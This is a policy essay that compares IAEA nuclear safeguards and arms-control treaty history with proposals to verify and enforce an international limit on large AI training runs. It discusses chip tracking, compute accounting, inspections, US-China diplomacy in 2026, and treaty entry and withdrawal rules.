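The IAEA plans inspections around an amount of material and a deadline for detecting that it is missing. The amount, called the significant quantity, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Both figures allow for the material a state would lose while making a weapon's parts.

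The deadline depends on how much work the material still needs. The conversion times below assume that the state has everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into weapon parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
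| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection targets come from an older IAEA glossary and apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity. For plutonium metal, the target is about three times the conversion time, so a well-prepared state could finish the weapon parts before inspectors noticed anything missing.

Money partly explains why the targets are not stricter. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members already disagree about its budget. The agency can change its uranium figures without amending the NPT, but they have stayed the same since 1980.

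Plutonium is harder to count when it is a liquid or powder. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also use cameras and seals, which can reveal a theft too small for the measurements to show.

All of this depends on inspectors having access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025. That is more than ten significant quantities, and the target was to detect a loss within one month. Five months later, inspectors had still not seen the material, and the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning it could no longer connect its earlier counts with what was there now. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day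 before the attacks began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors had still not visited that plant or returned to the bombed sites.

### What inspectors could count for AI

Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and track it to a registered data centre.

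Large data centres are also visible from outside, mainly because of their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility with the time each facility would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the Scher draft bans training, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

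| H100 chips | Power | Visibility if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks much like other commercial buildings | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | About 8 months |

A monthly visit, the IAEA's standard for plutonium, could miss an entire run at either of the two larger sizes. Counting chips during the visit would not help, because a banned training run leaves every chip in its rack, whereas taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves the store short by that amount.

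Inspectors therefore also need records of what the chips computed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and they then check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation:

unexplained FLOP = FLOP the chips could have performed − FLOP in verified jobs

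Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at 50% use would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors could account for 95% of that, about 6.5 × 10^23 would remain, which is below the Scher ban's threshold but more than six times its limit on post-training. At a data centre with ten times as many chips, the unexplained 5% would be enough for a banned run. As with the 80 kilograms of plutonium, a small percentage error at a large facility can hide a serious violation.

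### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed schemes. Inspectors would make four checks, confirming that a developer's declared jobs took place as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that known data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. The scheme has six layers, each meant to cover all four checks, so that the parties could still verify compliance if one layer failed.

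The first layer of checks is inside the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software. That software could record which code, data and model each job used, and sign the record with a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors could then check the records for banned jobs or gaps. Chips could also be designed to work only with a current licence, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's computers.

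Some of the technology for checking compliance exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets an agreed program examine secret data without revealing it to the other side. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But chips with this feature are probably not secure enough to resist a government that owns them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

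The second layer is a set of network taps, separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so inspectors could compare the sample with the declared job and notice if the chips were running a different one. Simple taps could go between servers, but tapping all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware. Engineers also have to develop a reliable way to recognise a job from its traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type of secure device for monitoring chips could be ready for existing hardware in under two years.

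In the third layer, sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors rerun random parts of the declared job to see whether the results match. If the chips drew more power or ran longer than the job needed, they may also have been doing other work. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but researchers still need better estimates of how much power a given job should use, and tests that a false declaration cannot pass. The sensors might also have to be installed on millions of chips.

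The reruns need a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could supply and operate the machines while the inspected side guarded the building and controlled what information left it. Nobody has yet built such a facility for a treaty. To find hidden data centres, both the network and sensor layers would rely on tracing chips from factory to destruction, or on locked servers that stop working without approval.

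The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblowers could report violations of any kind, especially if they could see what their employer had declared and met inspectors regularly. Interviews might expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts. National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other government's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of suspicious activity from them. These methods already exist, though an agreement would have to create protections for whistleblowers and rules for interviews. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a project on that scale would be hard to keep secret. But a government could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and developers will need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

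The technical layers for verification were still not ready at the end of 2026. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a treaty pausing training at that point would probably have meant shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

A total pause would also be easier to check than a limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips run only permitted models from the probably harder task of checking that training stays below a set number of FLOP. For a pause, Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between small groups of chips. The groups could still send text to users but could not exchange the far larger amounts of data needed to train a big model together. Under a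 limit, inspectors would have to let some of that data through and measure it, which may make inspections more intrusive than under a pause.

### Where the proposals agree

Baker and colleagues' scheme is one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request, and six include satellite surveillance. This overlap is only weak evidence that the measures would work, because the proposals draw on much the same research and two have the same lead author.

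The proposals focus less on chips outside the system. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and only two include searches for illegal chip sales. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measures for finding hidden data centres.

This is a serious gap, because nobody knows where many of the existing chips are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips might still be unaccounted for after further tracing. If those chips were equivalent to H100s, 1% of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over two days.

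Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors would need to make this search only once, when the agreement began, if they tracked every new chip from then on. They think a facility with 10,000 chips would probably be found if nobody hid it, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The comparison also leaves out consumer graphics chips, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation.

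### Evidence from past treaties

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry stays civilian, while in arms control, rival states check each other's weapons. A limit on AI training would need some of both, because companies own most of the chips but governments would fear each other's secret projects.

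In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre compared inspection by rival states with inspection by international institutions, using 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties used inspectors from the rival state 95% of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. The institutions used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as rival states inspecting each other.

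The study concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring by a new international body, with visits when something looks wrong. Its data show that governments have repeatedly let international bodies monitor them remotely. They don't show whether remote monitoring caught more violations, because the study counts only what treaties provided for. International bodies may also have been allowed more remote monitoring than rival governments because of what they were checking. The IAEA can leave a camera in a civilian fuel store, but few governments would accept a rival's camera in a missile factory. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory for thirteen years and checked the vehicles leaving it.

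The ratio may also understate how much rivals relied on remote monitoring, because they watched each other by satellite. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with remote monitoring are in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not give the counts behind the ratio, and with only 99 mechanisms, a few treaties could account for much of it. The sample also omits governments that refused any checks. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

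The new body would find it harder to hire staff than the nuclear and chemical agencies do, because it would be competing for many of the same people as the companies it inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Objections to inspecting data centres

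Some critics reject the comparison with arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, says it is a "category error" to count and cap a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon. This is a good argument against counting "AI", which is in everything from phones to hospitals. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, because the institute itself describes AI competition as a contest over inputs such as chips, factories and energy, which inspectors can count.

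Protecting secrets during inspections is a harder problem. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that one data centre may serve commercial customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can deploy computing power, or which buildings are used for military work. A government could also store records that look harmless now and use more capable AI to extract secrets from them later.

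Baker and colleagues propose giving inspectors only a narrow result, such as whether a run passed or failed. Daley would go further and let the inspected country verify what inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers this approach unproven against a government. Even the location of a data centre can be sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the risk of attack. Governments may now be more cautious about disclosing locations, because several of the Iranian plants bombed in 2025 were on the IAEA's list of declared sites.

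Inspectors could also miss small or scattered computation. Developers are learning to divide a training run among several sites, so inspectors can't safely ignore every data centre below a certain size. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Tracking chips would make it harder to assemble a large scattered system in secret, but it would not reveal a small job on chips that inspectors already knew about.

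The strictest limits would require inspectors to find smaller training runs than Baker and colleagues had in mind. They designed their scheme for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s at 50% use for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. The scheme suits Miotti and Aguirre's proposed ban, with its threshold of 10^27 FLOP, much better. Enforcing the Scher ban would require closer supervision of each site, which is one reason the draft would move chips into monitored facilities and station inspectors there.

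Daley's broadest warning is that no amount of monitoring can prove that no violation has occurred. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, but there was no scientific way to determine whether three visits were enough. The governments could not agree, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of that year left underground tests legal.

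Daley expects the same argument over AI to escalate. A government that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. They can also present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that a limit is unverifiable.

Daley accepts the argument that inspectors don't need certainty if the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. If a banned run had to get past three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government planning a secret run could prepare for all three at once. The IAEA also accepts some risk, as its detection targets show. Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before negotiating,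 so that they have shared evidence to draw on in later disputes. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

### How far the nuclear difficulties recur

Undeclared sites pose almost the same problem for AI as for nuclear weapons. Iraq enriched uranium where inspectors did not look, and a government could train a model in a data centre it had not registered. Inspectors would need a right to visit such places, like the one in the Additional Protocol, and the agreement should specify how to interpret a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could presume a violation. Secrecy is also a problem in both cases and is probably worse for AI, because the same chips can do permitted and banned work on the same day.

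The supply of AI chips should be easier to control than the supply of nuclear material and technology. Many countries mine uranium, and the Khan network showed that centrifuge designs can spread, but Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. The parties could therefore track new chips from the start, which the IAEA was never able to do for uranium, although they would still have to find the chips already sold.

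Detecting a violation late is worse with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors who discover that plutonium is missing can still hope to find and secure it, but a developer can copy a finished model to many places, and no later inspection could show that every copy was gone. Inspectors would therefore have to notice a banned run while it was still under way, which is a stronger argument for continuous monitoring than the record of past treaties.

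Hidden chips, unlike hidden plutonium, also become more useful as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, then four years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do work that would take 81,000 today. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely, and think its main use would be to give governments time to prepare defences.

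## Bringing in the United States, China and other states, and keeping them in

Inspectors can visit data centres only in countries that have accepted inspection, so an AI agreement needs the right members from the beginning. Governments could start with the few states that have the most computing power and admit others later. Alternatively, they could invite every country to negotiate, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

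### A small agreement or a universal one

An agreement among a few states would be quicker to negotiate and could still cover most frontier training, because nearly all the companies that do it are American or Chinese. Scher and colleagues would give only the United States and China seats on the first council.

Two countries are probably too few to enforce a limit. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, the machines that print them from the Netherlands, and much of their memory from South Korea. Data centres in other countries also rent chips to foreign customers. The United States tightened its rules on this in November 2026 to restrict Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country with no AI developer of its own could host a banned run by renting out chips. A workable first group would therefore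 include the main chip suppliers and the countries with the largest data centres, perhaps ten to twenty members.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because China does not accept that it is a state. The IAEA faces the same problem but still inspects nuclear material there, under older agreements that involve the United States.

A universal treaty would leave no country where a developer could lawfully do a banned training run. States that helped write the rules might also be more willing to enforce them. But every additional government can ask for something in return for joining, and some would ask for a lot.

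A treaty can start small and grow. The NPT needed only 43 ratifications to take effect and now has 191 parties. It survived without France and China, which already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. An AI agreement could start without Brazil or Nigeria, but it would need China from the start. It could not survive for long without a leading state, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to stop its own companies while the other's continued.

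### Rivals that limit themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967, during the Vietnam War. They could cooperate because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not require either to give up any warheads. A limit on AI training, by contrast, would restrict the leading countries more than anyone else.

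The United States and China share an interest in stopping others from getting powerful AI. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries discussed how to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. An agreement only on this would resemble the NPT and might be fairly easy to sign, but it would still let American and Chinese companies train larger models.

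The closer precedent for a training limit is an agreement in which rivals restrict their own weapons. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that states have signed such agreements only when they were roughly equal, or when one had concluded it could not win the competition. Mahmood cites estimates that American AI companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping China will then accept worse terms.

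The history mostly supports Mahmood, although rivals can be equal overall without having equal numbers. A 1972 American-Soviet agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted this partly because they had more bombers and could put several warheads on one missile. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could have, but in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

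A common limit in FLOP would give the United States and China the same maximum training run. The United States has far more chips, so it would give up more. This helps explain why, in September, Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House and Donald Trump resisted curbs, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. China may also be worried about the technology itself. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

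Waiting for a longer lead could backfire. In 1946 the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons and offered to give them up once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union would not accept controls while the Americans still had bombs, and it tested its own in 1949. Stalin had other reasons to refuse, so this case is only limited evidence. Training would also become more efficient during two years of waiting, so the limit would have to start much lower to have the same effect.

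Whether the leading country would accept a limit depends largely on what it fears. A government that fears only its rival's AI has good reason to stay ahead. A common limit becomes more attractive if the government also fears losing control of its own next model, because a larger lead brings that danger closer.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi's May summit ended without a signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

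Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

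The original hotline is a mildly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963 and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty about six weeks later. But they had been negotiating on nuclear tests since 1958, and there is no sign yet of similar talks on AI training. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

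Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

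The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
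- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. A government that took this seriously might well conclude that training needed a limit, but the proposal does not mention one. It also leaves open whether the compact would be a treaty. The G20 usually issues political declarations, which members adopt by consensus and no court can enforce.

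Britain is giving an international agreement priority over a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so it will be hard to persuade.

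The American government has also made two voluntary arrangements with companies. In June an executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In September six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

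| Step in 2026 | Participants | Is it legally binding? | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models before release (June) | US government and companies | No | No |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | United States and China | No treaty published | No |
| White House accord (September) | US government and six companies | No | No, but it provides for monitoring during training |
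| Human involvement in major military action (November) | United States and China | No treaty published | No |
| Manchester Compact (November) | Proposed by Britain to the G20 | Undecided | Not as proposed |

### Companies that hold the technology

No private company has ever owned a nuclear weapon. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the American wartime programme, but as a government contractor. A 1946 law then gave the government ownership of the country's bomb material. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and many of the chips, and they employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

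In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A chief executive can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and less directly, when users used the model maliciously.

Chief executives are not quite as free as a president, because a government can intervene. An October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. But officials acted after Anthropic had trained the models, and a limit on training would require them to act earlier.

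A treaty binds states, so each government would have to pass a law that binds its companies. This can delay compliance by years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and its chemical companies began filing declarations only in 2000. An AI agreement should require members to have such a law in force on the day the limit takes effect.

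Companies can also make an agreement easier to reach. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped work out how inspectors could visit their plants without learning trade secrets. In September 2026, according to Mahmood, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development. Mahmood describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. A binding limit would solve this problem by holding back their competitors too.

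But a company that favours slowing down in general may still oppose a particular limit. A company with a million idle chips would prefer a high threshold, while one that is behind might prefer a low threshold that stops the leader. Mahmood suspects that companies could use the White House accord as cover for cutting investments that lose money. Governments should therefore ask the companies how a limit would work in practice, but let people with no stake in it choose the threshold.

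### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear non-proliferation, thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading AI policymakers. One objection, from two experts whom Gibbons quotes, is that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Governments kept the bomb secret, whereas AI companies want as many customers as possible.

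Gibbons also objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison suggests a government effort with a clear endpoint, but companies are doing most of the work on AI and nobody knows what the endpoint would be. It also makes racing look like the natural policy.

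This is a good argument against copying the nuclear race, but a much weaker one against limiting training runs. Gibbons wants the American government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a limit on training is one way to provide that time. Gibbons also finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person.

Others still look to arms control for ideas. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices restrict later ones. Their argument is about timing and does not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. Rules for chips, for instance, are easier to agree on before companies have sold millions more of them.

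Much of the disagreement over the nuclear comparison comes from using it for two purposes. Nuclear history is a poor guide to what an AI model is or how it might cause harm, but it is more useful for understanding how rival governments bargain, because a government that fears cheating will want inspections whether the danger comes from plutonium or software. The chemical weapons and ozone treaties support this, since states also bargained over vetoes and deadlines in those negotiations. Even so, nuclear negotiators never had to deal with private companies that controlled the technology and sold it to the public.

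### What other states would want in return

A country without a leading AI company would give up the option of creating one and might have to open its data centres to inspectors. In return, it could reasonably ask for access to advanced models, for chips, or for a vote on the limit.

The NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy is the obvious model, but its record is mixed. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations. Many other parties have received help with nuclear medicine, farming or training. This help is useful, but it is much less than supporters of nuclear energy expected in the 1960s. AI could reach more countries, because a user needs little more than an internet connection.

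Sharing AI could also be safer than exporting reactors in one respect. A country that exports a reactor loses some control over it, as Canada learned from India's 1974 test, but a company can let foreigners use a model without giving them its weights, watch for misuse and cut off access if necessary.

Countries that depend on the service would worry that it could be stopped. A hospital system that relied on a foreign AI model would face the same risk as a power station that relied on foreign fuel. An AI agreement could copy the fuel bank by having an international body run permitted models in several countries and promise to serve every member that obeyed the limit. The body would keep the weights, so no member could train the models further.

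Access to models may still be too small a reward. Companies already sell their models in most countries, and several publish the weights of some models for free, so a government would gain little from a promise of access its citizens already have. Cheap or guaranteed access would be worth more, especially to poorer countries.

Chips would be a more valuable but riskier offer. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the second-tier H200. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own chips. The United States could offer better chips in exchange for inspection, much as nuclear suppliers ask buyers to accept the Additional Protocol. But a state that later left the agreement could use those chips for a banned training run. The offer would be safer if the chips went only to monitored data centres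 and worked only with a current licence.

A training limit would avoid part of the NPT's fairness problem, because the leading countries would also have to stop training models above the limit. But if American and Chinese companies could keep using models they had already trained above it, while nobody else could train an equal, other governments would compare those models to the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers. They would have a strong claim to use the models on fair terms.

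### How quickly an agreement could start

The nuclear amendments that took effect needed between 2 and 11 years, but agreements between a few rivals have often moved much faster.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers | May 1972 | October 1972 | 4 months |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months |
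| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months |
| NPT | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years |
| Comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | Not by December 2026 | 30 years so far |

Even the quick cases are slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At one release every three months, it would release 43 new models in the nearly eleven years that the physical protection amendment took to enter into force. That count overstates the difficulty a little, because many releases are improved versions of an existing model and need no new frontier run. But even if ratification took 20 months, as it did for the NPT, training would become about six times as efficient before the treaty took effect. Any schedule for lowering the limit should therefore start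 on the day of signature.

The United States could be the slowest state to join. Under the American constitution, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. For the 1972 freeze, President Nixon instead asked both houses of Congress for a simple majority. An AI agreement could be approved the same way, although a later president or Congress might find it easier to abandon than a treaty.

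Governments can also obey an agreement before it takes effect. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons from 1976, fourteen years before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect. Full inspections have to wait until the agreement takes effect, however, and in this case each side accused the other of exceeding the limit.

The drafters would also have to decide whose ratification is essential. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has not entered into force because some of them have not ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol instead required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialized countries that produced at least 55% of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could reach 55% only with Russia,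 which used its position to win European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

A similar rule based on computing power would work badly for AI. China has so few frontier chips that countries holding 90% of the world's total could bring an agreement into force without China's ratification. If the agreement instead required ratification by the United States, China and a few of the main chip suppliers and host countries, without specifying which, only the US and Chinese governments could each keep it from taking effect. That is far fewer than in the nuclear case, though those two governments have the most to lose from a limit.

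### Leaving the agreement

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain its reasons. No one else has the right to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day. The other parties have never agreed whether this was valid. The Security Council took no action against the withdrawal and imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

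North Korea ran a reactor and built a plutonium separation plant while it was a party to the treaty, and it kept both when it left. In 2009 the Security Council tried to make this harder for other states. Resolution 1887 affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged suppliers to demand the right to take back nuclear equipment and material from a state that withdraws. Suppliers would need that state's cooperation to collect anything, so that right is mainly a deterrent.

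An AI agreement would leave other states much less time to respond to a withdrawal. North Korea tested its first bomb 45 months after announcing its exit from the NPT. A state with a million H100s could finish even a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks. It could prepare its code and data during the notice period, then start the run the day that period ended.

A one-year notice period would give the other states more time to negotiate or prepare. Inspections should continue throughout that year, and the duty to keep existing chips under monitoring could continue after a withdrawal. A government determined to leave might ignore these rules, but expelling inspectors early would at least warn the other states. If the chips needed regular licence renewals to keep working, the other states could also stop renewing the licences.

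These measures would work best against a smaller country that depended on imported chips, and would do little to keep the United States or China in the agreement. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both after six months' notice. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept chips that the other can switch off, so each would stay only as long as it preferred the agreement to an unrestricted race.

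Forbidding withdrawal would probably keep the United States and China from joining. A right to leave reassures a government that it can get out if others cheat or the limit turns out to be a mistake. In more than half a century, only one NPT party has announced its withdrawal. Most of the others have stayed because they think they are safer in the treaty than outside it. The American and Chinese governments would need to believe the same about an AI agreement, and the agreement would have to survive changes of government in both countries.
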